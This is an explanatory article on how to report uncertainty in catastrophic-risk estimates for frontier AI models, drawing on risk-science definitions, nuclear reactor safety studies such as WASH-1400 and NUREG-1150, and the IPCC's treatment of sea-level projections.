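# How to report uncertainty in catastrophic-risk estimates for frontier AI models

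## Risk estimates and the kinds of uncertainty in them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, the organisations that test them and professional forecasters now publish estimates of how likely the models are to contribute to mass harm, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Some estimates give a single probability, while others give a range or only a word such as "low". The estimates also vary widely, and two groups' figures for human extinction from AI differ by a factor of 250.

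In 2026, developers cite these estimates when they decide whether to release an AI model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Unless readers can see which part of an estimate rests on tests and which on judgement, they cannot tell whether a new figure reflects a change in the AI model or only in the assessor's opinion.

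### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The definition of risk that many analysts start from comes out of the debate over nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the idea into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? One answer to all three is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, which might be a number of deaths. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

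*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Touzet and colleagues carry this over to AI, where the scenarios are events that AI causes or makes worse.

People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought was misleading. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths both multiply out to 10 deaths, but hardly anyone would prepare for the two in the same way. So Kaplan and Garrick kept probability and consequence separate and drew a risk curve, which shows, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

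They then argued that a single curve is also not enough. They used "frequency" to mean how often something would happen over many repetitions, which could in principle be counted, and "probability" to mean a degree of belief. They defined the probability scale with a lottery, in which "probability 0.632" is the confidence a person has, before drawing from 1,000 numbered coupons, of getting number 632 or lower. Aven (2010) explains that for a one-off situation, the *p* in a triplet can only be a degree of belief. An analyst seldom knows the frequency of a rare accident, but has degrees of belief about what it could be. Each *p*ᵢ therefore becomes a probability distribution over a frequency, and the single curve becomes a family of curves. The 90% curve shows, for each level of damage, a frequency that the analyst is 90% confident the true one does not exceed. Nuclear safety studies have used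 such families of curves.

Any list of scenarios leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that none has happened yet. This evidence is stronger when the record is longer. If the rate is constant and no event has occurred in *T* years, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*T* a year. A thousand years of combined reactor operation without an event would lower that bound to 0.003 a year. Four years of widely used chatbots lower it only to 0.75, which excludes almost nothing, and AI models have changed so much in that time that a constant rate is implausible. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk analysis, goes further and claims that people cannot yet even conceive of all the relevant events. If that is right, adding an "other" category shows that scenarios are missing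 but does not measure how frequent they are.

### From a test result to a yearly probability

The figures in reports on AI models vary widely in how directly they rest on data. Test results rest on it most directly. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. If they report that it correctly answered 80 of 100 questions on fixing failed virology experiments, other testers can rerun the questions. The result still depends on judgement, since somebody chose the questions and decided what counts as a right answer. With only 100 questions, it also has a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way. Many evaluators don't report even the sampling error. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that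 75% of the time the results came without any estimate of variability.

A score of 80 does not by itself measure uplift, which is how much an AI model raises someone's chance of causing a harm, compared with working without it. To infer uplift from the score, an analyst has to assume that the questions resemble the real work, that a novice would know what to ask, and that a search engine would not have helped nearly as much. A trial that compares people working with and without the model replaces some of these assumptions with data, but the analyst must still judge how closely the volunteers resemble attackers.

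Estimating the yearly probability of catastrophe also requires estimates of how many people will try to cause one, how many would succeed unaided, which safeguards would stop them, and how far the damage would spread. Suppose everyone agreed that an AI model doubles an attacker's chance of success. If unaided attackers would cause one catastrophe every thousand years, the model would add another every thousand years, but if they would cause one every million years, it would add only one every million. The added risk differs a thousandfold because it depends on the baseline rate, which nobody has measured.

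Touzet and colleagues point out that this baseline is missing, and they hold that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, never its output. A risk model explicitly sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm and attaches a quantity to each step. They also give an example of how a calculation can rest on an unstated assumption. If an analyst treats each phishing attack on a company as an independent try with the same odds, the calculation understates the chance that one eventually succeeds, because attackers learn from their earlier failures.

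### A die with three hidden faces

Analysts distinguish between kinds of uncertainty in such estimates. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, illustrates the difference with an example. Someone is about to roll a six-sided die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. What is the chance of rolling a star?

Part of the difficulty is chance. A player who had inspected all six faces still could not predict the roll. This is aleatory uncertainty, and it remains even when the process is fully understood. The other part is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The player does not know what is on the three hidden faces, and looking at them would remove this uncertainty. Until then, anywhere from none to all three of the hidden faces could have a star, so the chance of rolling a star is between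 1/6 and 4/6.

Two players, Ruth and Karl, try to narrow the range by thinking about the factory. Ruth believes that it prints exactly one star on every die, which makes the chance 1/6. Karl believes that it prints stars on half the faces, which makes it 1/2. They have seen the same three faces, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Uncertainty about which account of the die is right, rather than about the values that go into an agreed account, is structural uncertainty. It is epistemic because more evidence could reduce it. Lecture slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, likewise classify the choice of the "best" model of how plant operators respond as epistemic uncertainty. Ruth's and Karl's accounts are a simple example of incompatible risk models, because their assumptions cannot both be true and they give different answers from the same data. A few dozen rolls would settle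 their disagreement, but a catastrophe cannot be repeated a few dozen times to settle a disagreement between risk models.

The hardest case is called deep uncertainty, a term from long-term policy research. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applies it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the conceptual models that describe the forces at work, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Later summaries sometimes drop the part about values, as RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* does, and the first two parts are the ones that matter for writing down a probability. Ruth and Karl would be in this position if they could neither look at the die nor roll it, and could not agree on odds for each other's theory of the factory.

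Catastrophic AI risk fits the description. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports disagreement over both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. Analysts mostly handle this disagreement by writing several narratives. The paper considers this a practical failing because a narrative is hard to compare with a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk that triggers a stated action such as delaying a release.

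*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) reserves the word "ignorance" for situations in which an analyst cannot meaningfully state even a plausible range. The unlisted scenarios discussed in *Dark Speculation* fall into this category. Ruth and Karl's uncertainty does not, because they know that the die has six faces.

### What "objective" can mean

Assessments of both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty rest on beliefs, so Kutej and Rass's labels of "objective" for the first and "subjective" for the second fit poorly. A player who assumes that each face of a die is equally likely to land upward, for example, relies on beliefs about how factories make dice. The risk analyst George Apostolakis, quoted by Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), held that there is only one kind of uncertainty, lack of knowledge, and that analysts draw distinctions within it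 for convenience. The distinction is still worth drawing because it helps to know which uncertainty more testing could reduce.

Kaplan and Garrick illustrated how risk depends on the observer with a case from Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Before reaching in, the man would have said there was no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. But Kaplan and Garrick also held that two rational observers with the same total information must arrive at the same family of curves, and in that sense they called their definition objective.

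The case of Ruth and Karl seems to conflict with this principle. A defender can reply that the two do not really share all their information, since each brings different beliefs about factories. That reply saves the principle, but the principle then settles very little in an actual dispute, because no expert can write down a lifetime's background knowledge for another to adopt.

Data can sometimes settle a risk estimate, whatever people believed at the outset. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post, says this is true of asteroid impacts, for which astronomers can collect the necessary observations, but not of AI catastrophes. Its AI examples are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who start from different pictures of what the problem is, and the data don't show which picture is right. This seems right about extinction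 but is much less convincing about phishing, where there are new attempts and failures to observe every week.

A risk estimate can therefore be objective only in a modest sense. It is objective to the extent that it rests on data and a stated procedure that others can check or repeat. The parts that rest on someone's judgement, including the choice of risk model, are subjective. Even a calculation that uses thousands of test results may depend heavily on a model structure that one person sketched informally.

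Subjective estimates need not be arbitrary, though. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them, leaves a record that outsiders can inspect. Wilson and colleagues advise assessors to state how strong the knowledge behind each probability is. They also show how to give a range, such as 25% to 50%, when a single figure like 40% would suggest too much precision. Labeling the knowledge "weak" is not a criticism of the assessor, since even careful work on a question with little data should get that label.

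### Six levels of treatment

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of detail at which an analyst can describe this uncertainty, from naming a hazard to giving a family of risk curves. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented case, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
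| 0 | The hazard, with no quantities | An AI model could help attackers shut down a grid |
| 1 | The worst case | A national blackout lasting months |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | At worst, within reason, a regional blackout lasting a week |
| 3 | A best estimate | A central estimate of $50 million in losses a year |
| 4 | One risk curve, with chance and lack of knowledge merged | A 4% chance each year of losses above $1 billion, with similar figures for other amounts |
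| 5 | A family of risk curves, with chance and lack of knowledge kept apart | For losses above $1 billion: 2% a year on the middle curve, 0.3% on the 5th-percentile curve, 15% on the 95th |

The 4% at level 4 is roughly the average of the curves at level 5. It is twice the middle figure because a few pessimistic curves pull the average up, and a reader who saw only the 4% could not know that.

A higher level is not always better. If removing a hazard costs almost nothing, identifying it is enough. A full level 5 analysis can be complex and expensive, so Paté-Cornell discusses when it is justified. At level 2, which is customary in many engineering fields, the risk with the higher upper bound may have the lower average, because some analysts are more cautious than others about what counts as "plausible". So if two AI developers each publish a cautious bound, readers can't use those bounds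 to compare their AI models.

### One number or several risk models

Even at level 5, the analyst must weight every risk model that produced a curve before calling any curve the 95th percentile, and those weights may not be available under deep uncertainty. Suppose a bystander gives Ruth's and Karl's theories even odds. The averaged chance of a star is then 1/3, which is the right probability to use for a single bet. But it misdescribes the die whichever theory is right, because 1/3 would mean two stars, and Ruth and Karl both deny that there are two. Over 60 rolls, the bystander should expect about 10 stars or about 30, and only rarely 20.

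People who estimate the risk from a frontier AI model face the same choice on a larger scale. They can publish one number, one averaged distribution, or several incompatible risk models side by side. With the third option, they report each model's answer and separate the parts that were measured from the parts that rest on judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of presenting estimates in a form that helps decisions and still shows the uncertainty and the variety of pathways to harm.

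A good argument for reporting a single number is that whoever decides on a release has to choose, and two risk curves that cross cannot be ranked until someone reduces each to one figure. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this, though they warned that the reduction throws away a great deal of information. Reporting separate risk models shows the disagreement and spares the authors from inventing weights that no data support. But it leaves the weighting to readers who probably know less than the authors do, and an author can add an eccentric risk model just to widen the range.

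## Nuclear reactor safety studies

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers tried to estimate the probability of a core melt, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats until it melts and radioactive material can escape. No large commercial plant had ever had one. A 1957 US government study had estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that officials polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

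Fifteen years later, the government paid for a calculation, which Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed for three years with a team of about 60. It was published as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. The team had no core melts to count, so they broke the accident down into smaller failures for which records existed.

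### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation. The emergency cooling then either works or fails. If it fails, the core melts, and the containment building around the reactor either holds or leaks. Multiplying the frequency of the pipe break by the probability of each later step along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

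A fault tree supplies the probability for a single branch by working backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the plant has two emergency pumps, and either one can cool the core alone. Cooling fails only if both pumps fail. Each pump fails to start on one occasion in 100, so if the failures are independent, both fail on one occasion in 10,000. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, a broken pipe leads to a core melt once in 10 million reactor-years.

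Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a technician who sets both pumps wrongly on the same visit. Each pump still fails once in 100 tries, so tests of single pumps look exactly as they did before. But the shared cause now disables both pumps on one occasion in 1,000, and the chance of losing both is

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times the earlier answer. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. A third pump would not help much if the same technician maintained it. The chance of all three pumps failing independently would be below one in a million, but the one in 1,000 chance of a common-cause failure would not change.

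### The Reactor Safety Study

Rasmussen's team built these trees for two reactors, one of each main American type. For the first, the event trees contained about 130,000 conceivable accident sequences. The team removed the physically impossible ones, which left about 650, and then those that were much less likely than others with the same outcome, which left 78. They then added failure rates for equipment and people. For example, they assumed that in some circumstances an operator would forget to open a manual valve one time in 100, which made this error a hundred times more likely to cause the problem than a fault in the valve.

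The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The central estimate was fifty times the often-quoted figure of one in a million. Most of the difference came from small leaks and from routine shutdowns that go wrong, both of which contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks. This supports the study's method, since a poll of experts would probably not have identified these causes.

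The Reactor Safety Study cited almost 2,000 reactor-years, most of them military, without an accident that affected the public. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above about 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year at 95% confidence, which is thirty times the study's central estimate. Any more precise estimate depended on the fault and event trees and the failure rates used in them.

The team calculated error bounds by giving each failure rate a range, drawing values from the ranges many times and recording how the answer varied. But in the summary that most people read, these bounds appear mainly in small notes under the graphs, as a factor of 5 either way on probabilities and a factor of 4 on deaths. The text gives the one in 20,000 figure without a range. It also gives a probability of one in a million per year for an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors, about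 the same as for a meteor killing 1,000 people in a US population centre.

That comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. Another table in the same summary lists 170 additional cancers per year following an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year. Over thirty years, that rate would add up to about 5,000 cases. In a later history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that the team had presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

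### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress about the summary, the commission appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. They published their findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The reviewers thought event trees and fault trees were sound and that the regulator should use them more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain its error bounds were "greatly understated". They said the factor of 5 was too small but declined to offer a replacement.

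Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, given that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. One model assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². A second assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all of them do, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. The two answers differ by a factor of a million. The team used their geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

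Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this averaging method "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than 10⁻⁹, a figure that neither risk model supports. When data are this sparse, they preferred to report bounds and carry them through the rest of the calculation. The bounds must be narrow enough to be useful, they wrote, and they considered the model with independent rods too absurd to serve as a bound.

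The regulator's staff later found a better basis for estimating how often a reactor would fail to shut down. The shutdown system of a US-designed reactor had failed a test in Germany. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure probability four to five times that in WASH-1400. This suggests that the bad statistics had distorted the estimate less than one might fear, although nobody could have known that from the 10⁻⁹ figure.

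The reviewers also cited a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The fire knocked out several supposedly independent systems at once, and the last four of the plant's eleven relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours. Rasmussen's team assumed that the valves failed at random and calculated a 63% chance that they could have failed sooner, but the valves stopped because they had used up their compressed air. The reviewers noted that the same reasoning would give a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

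The reviewers accepted the use of expert judgement and agreed that the study could not have reached any number without it. They compared expert probabilities to racetrack odds, which match the results well over the long run. But they objected that readers could not tell which figures the team had measured, which it had judged and which came from a model. The team had also extended its results from two reactors to 100 without widening the bounds, even though many of the other reactors lacked a safety feature that cut one of the calculated risks tenfold.

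Bounds that are too narrow can also make the risk look smaller. The team usually reported medians and assumed log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. The mean of such a distribution is about 1.6 times the median if the 95th percentile is 5 times the median, and more than 8 times the median if the 95th percentile is 30 times the median. The expected number of deaths depends on the mean, so widening the distribution this much would raise it about fivefold, even with the same median.

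The nuclear industry's consultants disputed the review but agreed that the error bars in WASH-1400 were too small. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that they were too small by a factor of 13 and that the mean was most likely 12 times too high.

In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress its response. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to enclose the Lewis review with every copy of the study they sent out. The staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a decision. This distinction was sensible, because if every estimate is too low by the same factor, the ranking is still correct even though the absolute probabilities are wrong.

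### What Three Mile Island showed

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment largely held, and little radioactivity escaped.

The accident combined a routine shutdown, a small leak and human error. WASH-1400 had ranked all of these as important, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the regulator was neglecting them. So the accident supported WASH-1400's account of how cores melt.

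The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island provided only limited evidence about how often reactor cores melt. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the central rate in the Reactor Safety Study, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%, and at the study's upper bound it was about 11%. One accident is therefore a reason to suspect that the central rate was too low, but it does not refute the range. The accident also did not test the study's estimates for accidents that kill thousands of people, because the containment held.

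### NUREG-1150 and its families of curves

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Lewis and colleagues had called WASH-1400 "inscrutable" and its peer review inadequate. The second draft of NUREG-1150 went through two peer reviews, one for the Commission and one for the American Nuclear Society.

*Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* describes a new formal process for collecting expert judgements, which the analysts developed in response to criticism and used for the issues likely to contribute most to the risk. This process made possible a full uncertainty analysis, which WASH-1400 had lacked. Panels of specialists considered questions that experiments had not settled, such as how a containment building would respond to a melting core. Each expert could use the physical model they preferred, and answered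 with a probability distribution. The analysts then pooled the distributions with equal weights.

Pooling in this way keeps each competing model in the calculation. If the analysts had treated the control rods this way, with equal weights, about half of the runs would have used 10⁻¹², the rest 10⁻⁶, and none 10⁻⁹.

The reactor safety studies also separated chance, such as the weather on the day of an accident, from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the exact strength of a containment building. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran the analysis 200 times, with different values for the important uncertain quantities each time. It chose the values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each quantity's distribution into equally likely intervals and draws from every interval, so the samples include extreme values. Within one run the uncertain quantities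 stay fixed and only chance varies, so each run produces a complete risk curve, and the 200 runs together produce a family of 200 curves.

Analysts usually show a few percentiles and the mean rather than all 200, as in this invented family for one reactor. The entries are accidents per million reactor-years.

| Early deaths | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
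| 10 or more | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 100 or more | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The differences down each column reflect chance. On the median curve, accidents with at least 1,000 deaths are 40 times rarer than accidents with at least 10, because they require bad weather and a large population downwind as well as a melted core. The differences across each row reflect lack of knowledge. The outer percentiles differ by a factor of 200 for at least 10 deaths and 3,000 for at least 1,000.

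In the bottom row, the mean is twenty times the median, so a small number of pessimistic runs must account for most of the mean. An analyst can check what those runs have in common. If they all assume a weak containment, containment strength is the next thing to study. Analysts calculate the percentile curves separately for each number of deaths, so the 95th-percentile curve may not match any single run.

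This is the most detailed of the levels that Paté-Cornell distinguished, but it still depends on choices that data cannot settle, such as the use of equal weights. A different panel would also have produced different percentiles. The curves show only the uncertainties that the analysts included. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, objects that plant risk studies assume that ageing does no damage and that reactor vessels cannot fail, although the Yankee Rowe plant had to close because its vessel had become brittle. If that is right, the true rate could lie above the 95th-percentile curve even if the sampling was done correctly.

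### Predicted and observed core melts

Commercial reactors around the world have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the central estimate in WASH-1400 implies about one core melt to date, and its upper bound implies six. In fact, three accidents have destroyed the cores of five large reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

Whether the central estimate looks bad depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. If the expected number is one, the chance of three or more independent accidents (the total if Fukushima counts once) is about 8%, while the chance of five or more (the total if it counts three times) is about 0.4%. The three Fukushima melts were not independent, since one tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies of all three reactors. Counting them as one accident is a fairer test of the estimate of how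 often accidents start, but counting them as three better reflects the risk to people who live near a plant with several reactors. Rasmussen's team had considered tidal waves and expected them to add little to the risk.

The comparison also mixes reactor designs, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different. The United States has had one core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, while the central estimate implies about a quarter of one. If the estimate were exactly right, the chance of at least one melt over that period would still be more than one in five. Half a century of operation therefore shows that the estimate was roughly the right size and perhaps too low, but it cannot show whether the estimate was off by a factor of 3.

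### Where reactors differ from AI models

Rasmussen's team could check parts of its work long before any core melted. For two reactor systems with enough operating history, the predicted failure rates were within about a factor of 2 of the observed ones. A British reliability group reported agreement within a factor of 4 for about 50 pieces of equipment. But Congress's auditors, who reviewed similar predictions for weapons and spacecraft, concluded that confidence in a prediction depends on how much testing the same or similar systems have had, and that nobody could accurately predict the reliability of major new systems. The team replied that reactors consist of pumps, pipes and valves that other industries had used for years.

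As Touzet and colleagues explain, AI developers fit a model's internal structure to data and have no complete blueprint of how it works, so they have no parts list from which to start a fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but they cannot do this for a general-purpose AI model, which operates in open-ended settings.

WASH-1400 also left out deliberate acts such as sabotage. This was a minor omission for a reactor study, but many of the feared AI catastrophes begin with someone who wants to cause one. Failure rates from past accidents are a poor guide to attacks because attackers learn from their failures.

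The trees can still help lay out the steps of an attack and show which safeguards share a weakness. Lewis and colleagues recommended this use for cases without adequate data. Analysts should map the possible sequences, state the limits of what they know, and give at most bounds for quantities that nobody can estimate.

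## Climate assessments

Rasmussen's team averaged two conflicting models of a control-rod failure. Separate research groups have built dozens of models of the whole climate, and these also give different results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses published research for governments, has had to report such differences since its first assessment in 1990. It has changed its method for sea level several times.

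### Why the spread of an ensemble is not a probability

An ensemble is a collection of model runs that address the same question. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research groups around the world feed the same greenhouse gas scenarios into their own climate models and compare the results. If 18 of 20 models project less than 4 °C of warming by 2100, it doesn't necessarily follow that the chance of staying below 4 °C is 90%.

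That would follow if the models were independent random draws from a population centred on the truth. But research groups share code, check their models against the same observations and make similar simplifications. For example, clouds are too small for most climate models to simulate individually, so the groups approximate them. If 12 of the 20 models use the same approximation, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one model's result. And a process that every group leaves out doesn't widen the spread, however important it is.

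IPCC authors correct for this by judgement. In the Fifth Assessment Report (2013), they took the range that contained the middle 90% of the model results and gave it a probability of only about 66%. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains where this correction came from. For one measure of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, several lines of evidence supported a 66% range that matched the models' 90% range. The IPCC authors then applied the same correction to the models' other long-term projections, including those for sea level. If the results follow a bell curve, this multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.7.

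Some correction is better than none, but a factor that suits the climate's response to carbon dioxide may not suit sea level, where much of the uncertainty comes from ice sheets. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis on the IPCC, Harris (2021) argues more broadly that the panel's methods for turning ensembles into probabilities are incoherent, whether the probabilities are taken as objective or subjective.

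### Weighting models by past skill

Bayesian model averaging is a more systematic way to combine models. It treats the question of which model is right as one more uncertain quantity:

*p*(*y* | *D*) = Σₖ *p*(*y* | *M*ₖ, *D*) × *p*(*M*ₖ | *D*), where *p*(*M*ₖ | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | *M*ₖ) × *p*(*M*ₖ)

Here *y* is the quantity to forecast, *D* is the past data and *M*ₖ is the *k*th model. The combined forecast is an average of the models' forecasts, weighted by the probability that each model is right. The analyst sets a starting weight for each model, *p*(*M*ₖ), then raises or lowers it according to how probable that model made the data.

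In an invented example, model A projected 35 mm of sea-level rise for the past decade and model B projected 50 mm, each with a standard error of 5 mm. The sea actually rose by 40 mm. That is one standard error from A's projection and two from B's, which makes the observation about 4.5 times as probable under A. If the models started with equal weights, A now has 82% and B has 18%. Suppose A gives a 2% chance of more than 1 m of rise by 2100 and B gives 80%. The combined chance is

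(0.82 × 0.02) + (0.18 × 0.80) ≈ 0.16

After a second decade with the same errors, A's weight would be 95% and the combined chance only 6%. This is reasonable if one of the two models is right, which the method assumes. If both are wrong, the weight still moves towards the one that fits better, so the forecast can become very confident without being accurate.

Suppose instead that both models projected 38 mm for the past decade, because they differ only on whether Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse later in the century. The data are equally probable under both models, so they don't change the analyst's initial weights. The chance of more than 1 m is 41% with equal weights, and 10% with weights of 90% for A and 10% for B. Weighting models by skill therefore requires observed outcomes for which their projections differed.

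For many questions, climate scientists can check predictions against observed outcomes. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, point out that some climate models reproduce past Arctic temperatures better than others, and that giving the poor ones less weight improves predictions. For sea level, *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* compares the Fifth Assessment Report's projections from 2007 onwards with observations and finds them highly consistent. This consistency is good evidence about processes already under way, such as the expansion of seawater as it warms, but hardly any evidence about an ice-sheet collapse that has not begun.

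### The likelihood and confidence scales

IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and confidence is a judgement of how good the basis for a finding is. In the Fourth Assessment Report (2007), the group that covered physical science mostly used likelihood while the group that covered impacts used both, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). To make the groups more consistent, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out common definitions, which authors also used for the Sixth Assessment Report. The likelihood terms have these meanings:

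| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely". When authors know enough, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a full probability distribution or a numerical range instead of words. This also avoids a problem found in experiments, that readers attach different numbers to the same word. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, because the phrase means a probability of 33–66%, which is a claim about the world.

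To assign confidence, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge confidence on a five-point scale from very low to very high. No formula converts the ratings into a confidence level, and under the guidance, confidence should not be interpreted as a probability.

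The rule for using the scales together depends on how much the authors know:

- If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings.
- If they know the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they state their confidence when they can.
- If they can give a range, they add a likelihood for it when possible, and otherwise only a confidence level.
- If they can give a probability or a full distribution, they report that. Their confidence should then be high or very high, and they need not mention it.

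A likelihood given without a confidence level implies at least high confidence. Authors who are less sure of a probability must say so. They must also give a "traceable account" in the chapter, which describes the evidence and explains how they reached the judgement.

### Sea level in 2100

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests largely on ground below sea level, and floating shelves of ice at its edge hold back the ice behind them. If warm water or surface melting destroys the shelves, the ice may retreat in two self-reinforcing ways. In marine ice sheet instability, the edge retreats onto deeper ground, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. In marine ice cliff instability, the loss of a shelf exposes a cliff too tall to support its own weight, which breaks off and exposes another. Researchers disagree about whether the cliffs would fail and how fast.

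*Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, 2021), the sea-level chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report, gives two sets of projections for a world with very high emissions. One covers only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence. The other also includes ice-sheet processes that are deeply uncertain because they are poorly understood, there is little data for testing the models, and the results change greatly with uncertain inputs. All figures below are in metres of global rise by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, and run from the 17th to the 83rd percentile.

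| Source of the rise | Medium-confidence processes only | With low-confidence processes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expansion of warmer seawater | 0.24–0.36 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.09–0.18 | 0.09–0.59 |
| Antarctic ice sheet | 0.03–0.34 | 0.02–0.56 |
| Glaciers | 0.15–0.21 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Water stored on land | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Total | 0.63–1.01 | 0.63–1.60 |

The assessment calls only the first total, 0.63 to 1.01 m, a "likely" range. It gives no likelihood for the second, whose 95th percentile reaches 2.3 m, because the chance that the ice-sheet processes would raise the sea so fast could not be robustly quantified. Most of the discussion of collapse concerns Antarctica, but in the table the upper figure increases more for Greenland.

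Kopp and colleagues, many of whom worked on the chapter, explain how the chapter's authors produced both ranges without weighting the competing models. They made four probability distributions for total sea-level rise, each with a different treatment of the ice sheets. Two drew on large comparisons of ice-sheet models. A third used a single Antarctic model that allows ice cliffs to collapse, and the fourth used experts' estimates.

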